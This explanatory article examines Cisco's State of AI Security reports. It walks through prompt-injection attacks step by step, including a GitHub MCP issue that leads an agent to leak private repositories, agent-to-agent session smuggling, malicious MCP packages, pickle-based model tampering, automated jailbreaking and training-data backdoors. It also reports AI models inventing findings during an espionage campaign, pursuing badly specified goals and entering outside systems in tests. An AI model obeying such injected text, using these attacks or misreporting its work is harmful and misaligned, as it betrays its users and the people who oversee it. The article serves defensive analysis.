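# Cisco's State of AI Security report

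## What is the State of AI Security report, and who publishes it?

*The State of AI Security* is an annual report on AI security from Cisco, the American maker of networking equipment. Cisco has published two editions, one in March 2025 and one in February 2026. Each covers roughly a year of attacks on AI systems, attacks that used AI, government action on AI, and security research, with a separate part on the work of Cisco's own team. Cisco addresses the report to security and business leaders on its download page, *The State of AI Security* (2026), and also to policymakers in the post that launched the second edition.

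The State of AI Security report is closer to a literature review with a news digest attached than to an opinion poll, though its title sounds like a survey's and the figures the press quotes most are percentages of companies. Cisco publishes its polls separately. Cisco's *Cybersecurity Reports*, a list of its publications, has a different entry for the AI Readiness Index, a yearly poll of business and IT leaders, and Cisco's *Relentless Defense* (2026) is based on answers from 8,000 security practitioners. The State of AI Security report borrows some adoption figures from the Readiness Index, but most of the rest depends on studies and incidents that a reader has to judge one at a time.

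### The basic terms

Much of the vocabulary follows from how language models receive input. An ordinary network separates the data passing through it, the logic that routes the data, and the settings an administrator controls. A language model receives all three through the prompt. Amy Chang, who leads the Cisco team behind the report, makes this contrast in a set of conference slides (Chang (2026), in *AI Security at Cisco and Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework*). A model therefore has no reliable way to tell its operator's instructions from instructions in a document it is summarising.

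In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in the model's input, either directly or inside a document or web page, and the model then acts against the wishes of its operator or user. These instructions can reach the model even if they are invisible to a human visitor. A jailbreak is a prompt or conversation that gets a model to produce what its safety training should make it refuse. The two overlap, and writers often confuse them, but a person who types a jailbreak usually wants the forbidden answer, while the user during a prompt injection may not know that anything is wrong.

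Few companies train a large model from scratch. Many start with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and then fine-tune it, which means training it further on narrower data such as their own support tickets. The datasets, model files, software libraries and tools that they take from other parties make up the AI supply chain. According to Chang's slides, Hugging Face, a public repository, has more than 1.9 million models and 450,000 datasets, and most companies let such files past their normal security controls. Data poisoning is tampering with training data to change how the trained model behaves, for instance so that it misbehaves only when its input contains a particular phrase.

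An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out tasks in several steps, with limited human involvement. Chang says that an attack on a plain chatbot makes a model "say" something, while an attack on an agent makes an application "do" something. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect language models to outside tools and data. Whoever offers a tool runs an MCP server, which supplies a written description of the tool. The model uses this description to determine when to call the tool. Because the description enters the model as text, an attacker can also hide an instruction there.

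### How Cisco came to publish it

Cisco bought much of its expertise in AI security. In August 2024 it announced a deal to buy Robust Intelligence, a start-up whose software automatically tested AI models for weaknesses and protected them once they were in use. Cisco did not disclose the price, and it already held a stake from an investment a couple of years earlier, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cisco snaps up AI model and data security startup Robust Intelligence* (2024). The purchase closed on 24 September 2024, according to an update to Cisco's *Fortifying the Future of Security for AI* (2024). In that post, Cisco said it planned to build the start-up's checks into the networking and security products that already carry customers' traffic, so that it could see all of a customer's AI traffic.

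Less than four months later, on 15 January 2025, Cisco announced a product called AI Defense, which it said would be available in March (Cisco, 2025). For companies that build AI applications, AI Defense finds the models in their cloud accounts, attacks them automatically to see where they fail, and screens for threats such as prompt injection and data leaks while the applications run. It also shows companies which outside AI tools their staff use and can block any the company has not approved.

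The research team behind the report developed alongside AI Defense. Chang describes a team of engineers, threat researchers, policy specialists and red teamers (people who attack a system in order to test it), some of whom joined when Cisco bought Robust Intelligence or other companies. They monitor attacks, publish research, write open-source tools and supply AI Defense with information about new threats. Several of the studies in the 2025 edition began at Robust Intelligence before the sale. Cisco's launch post lists them under "Original AI Security Research", which is a reasonable heading but does not mean that Cisco commissioned them.

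### The two editions

The first edition came out on 20 March 2025, according to the date on a reposted copy of the launch post, *Cisco Introduces the State of AI Security Report for 2025* (2025). Later dates also appear because Cisco's Middle Eastern office issued its own release that spring, which GulfTech News carried on 29 April as *Cisco Unveils Findings from its State of AI Security Report for 2025* (2025).

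The exact release date of the second edition is less certain. SecurityInfoWatch's *Cisco Warns of ‘Connective Tissue’ Risks in State of AI Security 2026* says it was released on a Tuesday. *The Agentic AI Security Crisis* (2026), published on 26 February by Intelligibberish, a minor site, says it came out "this week", which would make that Tuesday the 24th. This evidence is weak, and the 17th remains possible.

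For the 2026 edition, Cisco credits Chang, Tiffany Saade, Emile Antone and the wider AI research team. Chang's background is more in security operations and government than in machine learning. Cisco's profile of her lists senior cybersecurity posts at JPMorgan Chase, work as a staff director on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and service as a US Navy officer. According to a mid-2026 TFiR interview with her, *How to Secure AI Agents, MCP Servers, and LLM Supply Chains*, the team wrote the text in December 2025, and much had changed in the six months since. The current edition therefore describes the field as it stood about a year ago.

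The launch posts divide both editions in much the same way:

| Part | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | Prompt injection, data poisoning and extraction of training data; criminals' use of AI for social engineering (tricking people into helping an attack); agents as a risk for the year ahead | Prompt injection and jailbreaks; the AI supply chain; agents and MCP; attackers who use agents to run whole campaigns |
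| Policy | US state bills and early federal moves in 2025; the EU AI Act; British and Canadian cooperation; the Paris summit of February 2025 | The United States, the European Union and China |
| Research by Cisco's team | Automated jailbreaking, including of the DeepSeek R1 model; side effects of fine-tuning; poisoning of public datasets; extraction of training data | Open-weight models under attack in long conversations; four open-source tools |

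The largest addition to the 2026 edition is its coverage of AI agents. In March 2025, Cisco mentioned agents in a paragraph about the future, as something that seemed "ripe for exploitation". The 2026 edition, published eleven months later, discusses them throughout its threat section. Help Net Security's summary of that edition, *Enterprises are racing to secure agentic AI deployments*, gives more space to agents and the connections between them than to attacks on chatbots.

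MCP is new to the second edition's launch post because the protocol appeared only at the end of 2024, a few months before the first edition, and Chang told TFiR that her team took about half a year to conclude that MCP needed its own security tool. The second edition's post also adds China's policy. The 2025 post names American, British, Canadian and European measures, whereas the 2026 post compares three powers, including China, and omits Britain and Canada.

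The two launch posts differ in their claims as well as their subjects. The first mostly describes what attackers could do, while the second states that attacks researchers had worked out in the laboratory appeared in real incidents during the second half of 2025. This stronger claim needs evidence from incident reports, because a laboratory study can show that an attack works but not that anyone has used it.

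### What Cisco advises

The 2025 edition ends with recommendations for companies. Three appear in Cisco's launch post and four in the regional release, which Security MEA reproduces in *Cisco Introduces 2025 State of AI Security Report* (2025).

1. Manage risk at every point in the AI lifecycle, from the choice of outside models, data and software libraries through training to deployment.
2. Keep up ordinary security practice, such as access control (deciding who and what may reach a system), permission management and measures against data leaks.
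3. Follow AI security standards, and put the most effort where attackers are likely to look for weaknesses.
4. Teach staff which uses of AI the company allows, so that they do not, for example, expose sensitive data.

The launch post recommends two standards by name. The first is the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. It is a voluntary guide to how an organisation should identify, measure and manage the risks of its AI systems. The second is MITRE ATLAS, from the American non-profit MITRE, a catalogue of the methods attackers use against AI, which helps a company list what to defend against. Each method has its own number, so that two security teams can be sure they are discussing the same attack.

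In December 2025 Cisco released a third candidate, the Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework, with cross-references to the other two. A table in Chang's slides compares it on seven criteria with ATLAS, NIST's classification of attacks on machine learning, and two other groups of frameworks. Only Cisco's has a "Yes" on all seven. Cisco presumably chose the criteria, so the table is better evidence of what Cisco meant to cover than of how the frameworks rank.

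The advice is sensible and mostly unsurprising. The second item, to secure AI like any core technology and adapt existing policies to the new threats, is the most interesting because it conflicts somewhat with how Cisco promotes the report. Earlier in the regional release that contains this recommendation, Fady Younes, who runs Cisco's cybersecurity business in the Middle East and Africa, states that traditional approaches "are no longer sufficient" for AI. The two views are compatible, since familiar controls may be necessary without being enough. But Younes's claim is an argument for buying something new, and a company that followed only the recommendation could get quite far with what it already has.

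### Cisco's commercial interest

Cisco sells products meant to address most of the risks the report describes. The 2025 edition presents one of them, AI Defense, as a way to follow the report's recommendations, and Cisco's product pages for AI Defense list the 2026 edition as a featured resource.

Cisco's releases of the report and of AI Defense also fall close together. AI Defense was due on the market in the same month as the first edition. On 10 February 2026 Cisco announced the product's biggest expansion since its launch, with features to protect agents and the AI supply chain, and within weeks it published the edition of the report that focuses on those two subjects. In the product's data sheet, Cisco (2026) lists threats the product addresses, including prompt injection, jailbreaking, compromised model files and malicious MCP servers. The report's section on threats covers much the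 same ones.

Some of the people who work on the report also work on Cisco's AI Defense product. Antone, one of the three contributors Cisco names, is a senior product marketing manager for AI Defense, according to Cisco's invitation to a webinar about the report, *Unpacking the State of AI Security in 2026* (2026). Another of the webinar's three speakers was a vice-president of product marketing, and on the registration form Cisco asks to use visitors' details to send them offers. Chang co-wrote a product announcement in November 2026, *Cisco AI Defense to Add Anthropic’s Claude Mythos for AI Red Teaming* (Chang and Varakantam, 2026).

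Cisco's commercial interest probably affects what the report covers and emphasises, but it doesn't make any particular finding false. A company that sells a filter for prompts has good reason to write at length about prompts that get past a model's own defences, and less reason to discuss cheap precautions or dangers that no product addresses. It also has little to gain from reporting that a threat has turned out smaller than people feared.

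Readers can check much of the report, which counts in its favour. Much of the research it summarises is public, including work by people outside Cisco, so anyone who doubts a figure can go to the original and see which models the researchers tested and how. The four tools in the 2026 edition are open source. One generates malformed model files for testing other scanners, and the other three look for security problems in MCP servers, in the links between agents and in the add-on "skills" that extend what an agent can do. The MCP and skill scanners can connect to AI Defense, which Cisco sells, for extra analysis, but this is optional, and a company can use the MCP scanner without buying anything from Cisco.

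## Which attacks on models, supply chains and agents does it describe?

Cisco's claim that laboratory attacks became real incidents in late 2025 is true of only some cases in the 2026 edition. An observed attack is one that somebody used on real victims. In a demonstration, researchers make an attack work on systems they control, or find a flaw before there is any evidence of its use. A forecast describes something that has not happened yet. Press summaries describe all three in much the same words, but most of the cases come from other organisations' research, and the original reports usually make clear which kind each one is.

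### Instructions in a model's input

A direct prompt injection comes from the person typing, such as a customer who tells a shop's chatbot to ignore the shop's rules. An indirect one is placed in a web page or an email and reaches the model when an innocent user asks for help with that page or email.

Chang described indirect prompt injection to TFiR. An agent that visits a website to complete a task may follow instructions hidden there as if its user had written them. Images and screenshots can carry instructions too. Chang compared this to a self-driving car that stops because someone nearby has a stop sign printed on their shirt.

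Filters catch some of these attempts, but an attacker can phrase the same request in many ways. In IT Brew's *AI risks are getting more sophisticated*, Chang blames the nuance of human language, which lets attackers obscure what they want. Cisco expects attackers to adapt as detection improves. According to CIO Dive, a news site for IT managers, Cisco predicts in the 2026 edition that they will tamper with the databases in which AI systems store information for later use.

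### The machines that run the models

An attacker can also target the computers that run a model instead of the model itself. The 2025 edition gives two examples, and the evidence for them differs.

The first is a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit. A container is a package that runs a program in isolation from everything else on the same machine, and the toolkit gives containers access to NVIDIA's graphics chips, which do much of the world's AI computing. Wiz, a cloud security company, discovered that a container could escape this isolation. The toolkit checked something and used it a moment later, and an attacker could exploit the delay. A specially built container could then reach the host machine's files, according to the US government's vulnerability database (NVD's *CVE-2024-0132 Detail*). This matters most when a machine runs containers from people its owner has no reason to trust.

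NVIDIA released a fix on 26 September 2024. Vulcan Cyber, another security company, knew of no attacks that used this serious flaw when it wrote its advisory. Cisco was still right to single out the toolkit, because Wiz reported a similar escape in the same software in 2025.

The second example is Ray, an open-source framework that spreads AI work across many computers. An attacker who gets into it can hijack training, steal a model's parameters or use the machines to mine cryptocurrency, according to *Cisco The state of AI Security 2025 Annual report*, Adversa AI's summary of the 2025 edition. Oligo Security, an Israeli company, reported in March 2024 that attackers had been breaking into Ray servers for months. The attackers needed little skill because some companies had left Ray open to the internet, and it accepted jobs without a password. Its developers hadn't required one because they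 expected companies to keep Ray on a private network.

### Model files and where they come from

A downloaded model can run an attacker's code as soon as it is loaded. Python's pickle format, which developers often use to save models, stores a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and a tampered file can include an instruction that starts another program. Chang's slides describe the same danger in other formats, including the one used by Keras, a toolkit for building neural networks, where a model can contain custom code as one of its layers.

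Sleepy Pickle, a technique in the 2025 edition, goes further because its hidden code alters the model in memory when the file loads, for example to make it give dangerous medical advice. The altered model is never saved to disk, so someone who later inspects the stored parameters will find nothing wrong with them. Trail of Bits, an American security company, published the technique as a demonstration in June 2024. File formats that hold only numbers avoid this problem, but they don't protect against a model that somebody has trained to misbehave.

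The 2026 edition addresses that harder question of origin. In a passage quoted by IT Brew, it says most repositories "provide no cryptographic assurance of who trained a model", and they offer none about its training data or later changes. Such assurance usually takes the form of a digital signature. A publisher signs the file with a secret key, and anyone can then check that the file came from the holder of that key and hasn't changed since. But as Help Net Security's summary points out, people often convert, compress, merge and fine-tune models. Each step produces a new file that the old signature doesn't cover.

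Chang argues that such records help explain a model's failures. If a shop's chatbot starts sending customers Python code, she told TFiR, the shop needs to know whether bad training data or missing safeguards caused it. Without a record of where the model came from and what went into it, the shop can only guess.

Signatures would solve less of this than the complaint about repositories implies. A valid signature identifies the publisher but doesn't show that the training data was clean, and it offers no protection once someone steals the key. In Cisco's worst-case forecast, as described by CIO Dive, attackers steal a signing key for a platform like Hugging Face and use it to send out malicious model updates, all of which would pass the signature check. According to SecurityInfoWatch, Cisco calls a compromise on this scale a potential "SolarWinds of AI", after the IT management product that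 Russian hackers sabotaged to reach its many customers.

### How an agent leaks private data

The clearest agent case in the 2026 edition involves GitHub, the site where many programmers keep their code. A project on GitHub is called a repository and can be public or private. Anyone can report a problem with a public one by opening an "issue", and can propose a change to it in a "pull request". The attack was first described in Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), by a security company in Zurich, and it works like this:

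1. A developer connects an agent to GitHub through GitHub's official MCP server. The agent can now read the developer's public and private repositories.
2. The attacker opens an issue in the public repository and writes instructions for an AI agent into it.
3. The developer asks the agent to look through the open issues.
4. The agent fetches them. The attacker's text enters the model's prompt alongside the developer's request, and the model follows it.
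5. The agent opens the private repositories, using the access the developer gave it.
6. The agent copies what it finds into a pull request on the public repository, where the attacker and everyone else can read it.

Invariant Labs tried this on its own demonstration repositories, using Claude 4 Opus, then a very recent model from the AI company Anthropic. The agent published the names of private projects, the account holder's salary and a plan to move to South America. Help Net Security calls this a "documented case", which a reader could easily take to mean a breach, but Invariant Labs reported no victims.

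The attack is hard to fix because every part of the chain works as intended, so GitHub cannot solve the problem by patching the server. The application that Invariant Labs used asks the user to approve each action by default, but many users choose "always allow". Even those who don't will tire of reading every request, according to DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*. DevClass also quotes the programmer Simon Willison, who calls the combination of private data, malicious instructions and a way to send information out a "lethal trifecta".

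Willison's formula helps identify where to intervene. Invariant Labs recommends limiting an agent to one repository per session, which would block step 5, and sells software that enforces such rules. Another proposal was to show agents only text from people who already have permission to change the code, but DevClass calls this crude because it would hide many useful reports written by outsiders.

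In August 2025, GitHub (2025) announced that its MCP server now scans for secrets, such as access tokens, in what agents send to and read from public repositories. This partial defence blocks the theft of such secrets, but it would probably not have stopped the leak in the demonstration, because a salary doesn't look like an access token.

An attacker can also supply the tool itself. Morris, in *Security in 2026*, describes another example from the 2026 edition, in which a malicious tool could collect a user's entire chat history and send it to an outside server. The user has to install the malicious tool for this to work, whereas the GitHub attack works with trusted tools. Morris also reports that researchers examined more than 30,000 add-on skills for agents and found at least one vulnerability in over a quarter of them. That figure counts vulnerabilities whether or not anyone has exploited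 them.

### The package that copied people's email

In September 2025, an attack hit real users through "postmark-mcp", a package on npm, a public library of JavaScript software. The package let AI agents send email through Postmark, an email service for companies. Koi Security found that the first fifteen versions worked properly, but the sixteenth contained one extra line of code that sent a blind copy of every outgoing message to the developer's server.

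The malicious version came out on 17 September (The Hacker News, 2025), and Koi published its findings on 25 September (Infosecurity Magazine, *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*). The developer deleted the package after Koi got in touch, but that did not protect people who had already installed it. Postmark said that it had no connection with the package and had never put its MCP server on npm.

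Cisco describes the incident accurately, but nobody knows how much email the developer collected. Koi put downloads at 1,500 a week, assumed that a fifth of these were in active use, and treated each of those as an organisation sending 10 to 50 emails a day. That gives 300 organisations and 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails daily. Paubox, an email security company, puts total downloads at 1,643, so 1,500 looks more like the figure for one busy week than a steady rate. The estimate of 300 organisations could still be right, but it depends on Koi's guess about active use, and anyone who had stayed on an older version was safe.

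AI played a small part in the theft, since the same line of code would have copied email from any program that used the package. An agent makes the theft somewhat worse because it can send hundreds of messages without anyone looking at them, and because the extra address was in the tool's code, where the model would not detect it.

### Agents that mislead other agents

Agents increasingly hand work to each other, and a standard called Agent2Agent (A2A) lets them do so across companies. In October 2025 Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed how one agent could abuse such an exchange. Unit 42 built a financial assistant that requested market news from a malicious research assistant. The research assistant slipped extra messages into the conversation before delivering the news.

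In one experiment, these messages looked like harmless requests for clarification, and the financial assistant gradually revealed its settings, its tools and its earlier conversation with the user. In another, they led the assistant to buy ten shares the user had not asked for. An ordinary chat window would have shown the user only the news summary.

Help Net Security reports that Cisco gives the example of a research agent that tricks a financial agent into making unintended trades. Cisco probably took this example from Unit 42, which has a very similar one. The same passage mentions "session smuggling", Unit 42's name for the attack. Unit 42 says it has not seen the attack used in the wild.

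Impersonation is a simpler attack. An A2A agent identifies itself with a card that lists its name and skills, and a rogue agent can present a card that imitates a trusted one. Unit 42 says cryptographic signatures on the cards would stop this, but would not stop an attacker who took over the trusted agent itself. Cisco says theoretical risks from agents are becoming real, and IT Brew lists impersonation among its examples. But the evidence here for attacks between agents is a laboratory experiment.

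### Attackers who use AI themselves

In 2025 Cisco was mostly concerned with AI-assisted social engineering. *Cisco Introduces the State of AI Security Report for 2025* draws on research by Talos, Cisco's threat intelligence group, and predicts that tools able to handle images and sound as well as text will make such attacks far more common. The first edition also covers chatbots marketed to criminals, such as DarkGPT, which buyers can use without having to jailbreak a mainstream model.

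The 2026 edition describes a China-linked group that reportedly automated 80 to 90 percent of an attack. The figure comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that the group, which it calls GTG-1002, was using its programming agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations. The group claimed to work for security firms running defensive tests, and its software divided each attack into small jobs that looked innocent on their own. Claude searched networks for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data it took.

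The 80 to 90 percent is Anthropic's estimate of Claude's share of the hands-on work, based on the pace, volume and pattern of requests. The success rate was much lower, since the group targeted about 30 organisations and Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. People still chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from scouting to breaking in. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and its operator for two to ten minutes. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, including passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

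Outsiders can't recalculate the percentage, because Anthropic holds the records. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers and their methods, closely follows Anthropic's account of the campaign, but it calls the link to China "likely", while Anthropic says the state sponsored the group.

Help Net Security summarises cases involving three other countries in a sentence each, without naming original sources. Russian operators built language models into malware to generate disguised commands. This resembles LAMEHUG, which Ukraine's computer emergency team reported in July 2025, though Cisco may have meant another program. North Koreans used AI to create fake job applicants and earn money from remote work. Iranian groups used it for phishing and to process shipping data during a regional conflict. These reports describe real activity but are too brief to show how much difference AI made.

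Cisco expects such methods to spread from governments to ordinary criminals, who would rent hacking agents on the dark web, according to CIO Dive. Malpedia's entry for Anthropic's GTG-1002 report gives some sign of wider misuse. It also lists an Anthropic misuse report from September 2026, tagged with 37 numbered groups. The tags alone don't show whether any of those groups rented an agent or let one run a whole attack.

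### How the warnings have held up

| Case | First reported by | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Break-ins through Ray | Oligo Security | Observed |
| NVIDIA toolkit flaw | Wiz | Flaw found; no known attacks when patched |
| Sleepy Pickle | Trail of Bits | Demonstration |
| GitHub issue with hidden instructions | Invariant Labs | Demonstration |
| Fake Postmark package | Koi Security | Observed |
| Research agent that triggers a share purchase | Unit 42 | Demonstration |
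| China-linked espionage with Claude | Anthropic | Observed |
| "SolarWinds of AI", tampering with stored memory, hacking agents for rent | Cisco | Forecast |

In both observed attacks on AI systems in this table, the attackers used old methods (an unprotected server and a malicious software package) and didn't need to fool a model. The attacks specific to AI, in which hidden text or another agent takes control of a victim's agent, are all demonstrations. GTG-1002 did fool a model, but only to use it against other people's networks.

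In mid-2026 Chang told TFiR that attackers had recently compromised Meta's assistant, Meta AI, to take over people's accounts, and she described this as prompt injection. If she is right, this is an observed attack of the kind missing from the table.

Later events have supported the report's supply chain warnings. In March 2026, soon after the second edition appeared, attackers compromised LiteLLM, an open-source library that lets an application use many companies' language models through one interface. Cisco had named "a widely used AI library" as a possible target in its forecast, although it imagined a mass attack serious enough to force governments to act. In June, a package on npm posed as an official MCP server for a popular database, according to OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026), an entry in a public list of software vulnerabilities. The package sent the name of the user's computer to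 an outside address as soon as it was installed. Security researchers sometimes do the same to test whether people will install a fake, so this may not have been a crime.

Cisco's *Shields up* (2026), a guide for customers published in June, is mainly about AI that finds weaknesses in other systems, whereas the report's February edition concentrated on weaknesses in AI systems and their connections. The guide followed Cisco's work with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, two models that their developers had released only to selected users. Cisco now expects less skilled attackers to exploit flaws that once required an expert, and the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use to shrink to minutes or seconds. Old equipment that no longer receives updates would be in the most danger.

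These are forecasts as well, and Cisco gives no test results from the two models to support them. The real incidents in the guide are more modest and cautiously worded. Proofpoint, a security company, suspected one group of using a language model to write scripts. Google's Mandiant described the potential use of AI to fake a video of a chief executive. Cisco's main advice is to install updates quickly, replace unsupported equipment and limit what each user and agent can reach. It says doing these basics better will often reduce risk sooner than new technology alone.

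In the guide, Cisco proposes to stop giving every minor flaw its own entry in the public register of vulnerabilities, arguing that the entries overwhelm security teams and help attackers find weaknesses. That may be true, but the proposal deserves more suspicion because customers would also learn less about flaws in Cisco's products.

Cisco's guide told companies to run the most advanced models only in tightly closed environments, because Mythos Preview, though usually well behaved, had shown rare but severe failures, such as pursuing a badly specified goal. This advice soon looked prescient, as AI developers disclosed between July and September 2026 that their models had entered real outside systems during security tests. The February edition had warned companies against giving AI "unsupervised control over critical business functions", as CIO Dive reports, but most of the threats it describes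 begin with a human attacker, unlike these incidents.

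## What did the research it summarises find?

The original papers support most of the research findings in the two editions, but Cisco's summaries overstate the results in three cases. The studies from before 2025 tested models that few companies would choose today, so their exact rates are outdated, though their findings about how safeguards fail are less so.

### Fine-tuning and the "22 times" figure

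A company that fine-tunes a model on its own material can accidentally weaken the model's safety training. The 2025 edition's evidence is a 2024 experiment by the team from Robust Intelligence, which Blaine Nelson describes in full on Cisco's blog.

The team compared Llama-2-7B, a small open-weight model from Meta, with three versions, called AdaptLLM, that Microsoft researchers had trained further for biomedicine, finance and law. None of the three was designed to be harmful. The team took jailbreak prompts from a published benchmark and removed those that asked for nothing harmful or used encodings the models couldn't read. It gave the remaining 250 to all four models, and people scored the answers from 0 to 4 on three criteria.

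| Measure | Llama-2-7B | Three fine-tuned versions |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the prompt (average) | 3.93 | 3.78 to 3.80 |
| Compliance with it (average) | 0.54 | 1.66 to 1.73 |
| Harmfulness of the answer (average) | 0.10 | 1.05 to 1.10 |
| Answers with a harmfulness score above 1 | 1.6% | 26.4% to 27.6% |

The understanding score is a useful check because a model that misreads a harmful request can look safe. All four models understood nearly every request, so the original model's better safety record came from its refusals.

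In the post, Cisco describes the last row in two ways: the fine-tuned models were "over 22 times more likely" to give a harmful response, and they had "over 22 times greater odds" of doing so. Only the second is right. Of 250 answers, 1.6 percent is 4, and 26.4 to 27.6 percent is 66 to 69. The fine-tuned models therefore gave about 17 times as many harmful answers (16.5 to 17.25). Odds compare harmful answers with all the others, which gives 4 to 246 for the original and 66 to 184 for the least harmful of the three versions:

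(66 ÷ 184) ÷ (4 ÷ 246) ≈ 22

The figure for the most harmful version is about 23. Odds and probabilities are nearly equal when an event is rare, but they differ here because the event occurs in a quarter of all answers.

Either ratio depends on a baseline of just four answers. With two more harmful answers from the original model, 16.5 times would have been 11 times. A rough 95 percent interval for the lowest odds ratio runs from 8 to 62, if one treats the answers as independent. (The counts, ratios and interval are calculations from Cisco's percentages. Cisco did not publish them.)

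Cisco's other headline figure, that fine-tuned models were "more than 3 times" as susceptible to jailbreaks, is a ratio of average compliance scores, so it doesn't mean that three times as many jailbreaks worked.

Even the bottom of that interval is a large effect. How widely the result applies is less clear, since the team tested one base model and three versions made by one group with one method. Cisco also doesn't report how many people scored the answers or how often they agreed. It hypothesises that safety training makes harmful answers less probable without removing the model's ability to produce them, and that later training can shift the probabilities back. If so, a company should retest a model after every round of fine-tuning. Cisco recommends this and sells a product that does it.

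### Automated jailbreaking

The 2025 edition also covers software that searches for jailbreaks automatically. *Tree of Attacks* (2023) describes a method called Tree of Attacks with Pruning, in which one language model writes attack prompts and another evaluates them. The attacking model branches each prompt into several variations, the software prunes the unpromising ones, and the cycle repeats up to a set limit. An earlier method, PAIR, had no branching or pruning. Branching raised the success rate, and pruning reduced the number of queries needed.

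In early 2025 Cisco's team used automated jailbreaking on DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. According to Cisco's product brief, the attack success rate was 100 percent for R1, 96 percent for Llama 3.1 405B, 86 percent for GPT-4o, 64 percent for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 36 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 26 percent for OpenAI's o1-preview.

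The brief doesn't give the number of prompts, but Cisco's announcement at the time said there were 50, drawn at random from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. The chart is consistent with that, since every percentage in it is a whole number of prompts out of 50. Out of 50, R1 failed on all of them and Llama on 48, a difference too small to rank them. The gap between R1 and o1-preview, which failed on 13, is much more reliable. Since o1-preview is also a reasoning model and had the lowest failure rate of the six, R1's result is better evidence about DeepSeek's safety training than about reasoning models in general.

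### How much of a news article a model will repeat

Language models memorise some of the text they learn from. In *Extracting Memorized Training Data via Decomposition*, Su, Vellore and colleagues (2024) tried to recover news articles from two unnamed commercial models. They asked for each article in small pieces so that each request would look harmless.

The researchers tried to recover sentences from 3,723 *New York Times* articles and 1,349 *Wall Street Journal* articles. They recovered at least one exact sentence from 73 of the *Times* articles, or 2 percent, and from 7 of the *Journal* articles, or 0.5 percent. They recovered more than a fifth of the sentences from only six *Times* articles.

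Cisco's brief says that Su and colleagues "successfully retrieved full articles" for less than a penny each. They claim to have retrieved only "large portions" of some articles, and they retrieved no exact sentence from the great majority.

The brief omits that the researchers included earlier sentences from the article in their requests, so they needed a copy of the text they were trying to extract. A publisher could use the technique to good effect to check whether a model has memorised its work, but it is a poor way to steal a document one has never seen. Cisco says in its launch post, *Cisco Introduces the State of AI Security Report for 2025*, that the research sheds light on how easily someone could take data "from enterprise AI applications", but the researchers tested published journalism in general-purpose models.

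As a control, the researchers ran the first round of the experiment on 900 *Times* articles published after the models' training data ended. Exact matches almost disappeared, with none for one model and only one article for the other. A looser measure, which lets about a tenth of the words differ, found near matches for one model in 20 percent of the older articles and 17 percent of the newer ones, so the exact matches are more reliable. Some exact matches could still be famous quotations that the model had learned from other sources, but a separate test found none of these in the articles with the highest yields.

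### Two results on poisoned training data

To poison a model, an attacker has to get bad data into its training set, and enough of it to have an effect. The 2025 edition reports on *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023), which studied whether attackers can get bad data in. One of the researchers worked at Robust Intelligence.

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images afresh. If a listed website's domain name expires, anyone can buy it and supply different images to everyone who downloads the dataset later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01 percent of the images in datasets such as LAION-400M, where that comes to about 40,000 images.

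The researchers showed that they could have poisoned public datasets, but they did not poison any. They bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and set up a server that answered every image request with "not found". The server logged more than 800 downloads that they could have tampered with. They then replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen image 60 percent of the time. A second version, meant to make a safety filter flag a chosen image as unsuitable, worked more than 90 percent of the time. These trials assumed a budget of $1,000, so the success rates don't correspond to the $60 estimate.

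The researchers also looked for signs that anyone had already used the attack and found none. Six of the ten datasets have since added a check that a downloaded image matches the original, but several later datasets did not include one.

The paper's other attack is more relevant to language models. Many developers train on the snapshots of articles that Wikipedia regularly publishes, and an outsider can predict when the snapshot will reach a given page. A malicious edit made just before then would stay in the snapshot even if a volunteer removed it from the site minutes later.

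*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) examines how many poisoned documents an attacker needs to get into a model's training data. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough and 100 were not, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training data. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

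The backdoor in these models made them produce gibberish when they saw a trigger phrase, which was more a nuisance than a danger. The researchers chose this effect because they could measure it during training. They also tested a backdoor that switched the model from English to German, and further training on clean data slowly weakened it. In their most worrying experiment, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests whenever a trigger was present. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly on their share of the data.

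According to Help Net Security's summary of the 2026 edition, 250 documents can implant backdoors without changing general performance. This is accurate, but it could lead a reader to imagine a secret command that makes a leading chatbot leak passwords. The study did not test whether 250 documents would be enough for today's largest models, which have far more than 13 billion parameters. The two papers together also don't show that $60 buys a backdoor in a chatbot, because the $60 buys images and the 250 documents were text that the researchers placed directly in the training set. A real attacker's documents would first have to get past the developer's filters.

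### Attacks over long conversations

Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) tested eight open-weight models in *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, the main piece of Cisco's own research in the 2026 edition. They sent each model 1,024 single prompts from a private collection. They also used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, to run multi-turn attacks with 96 harmful aims and five strategies, such as role-play and gradual escalation. These conversations lasted five to ten turns on average.

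| Model | Single-turn success | Multi-turn success | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | 21.97% | 92.78% | 4.2 |
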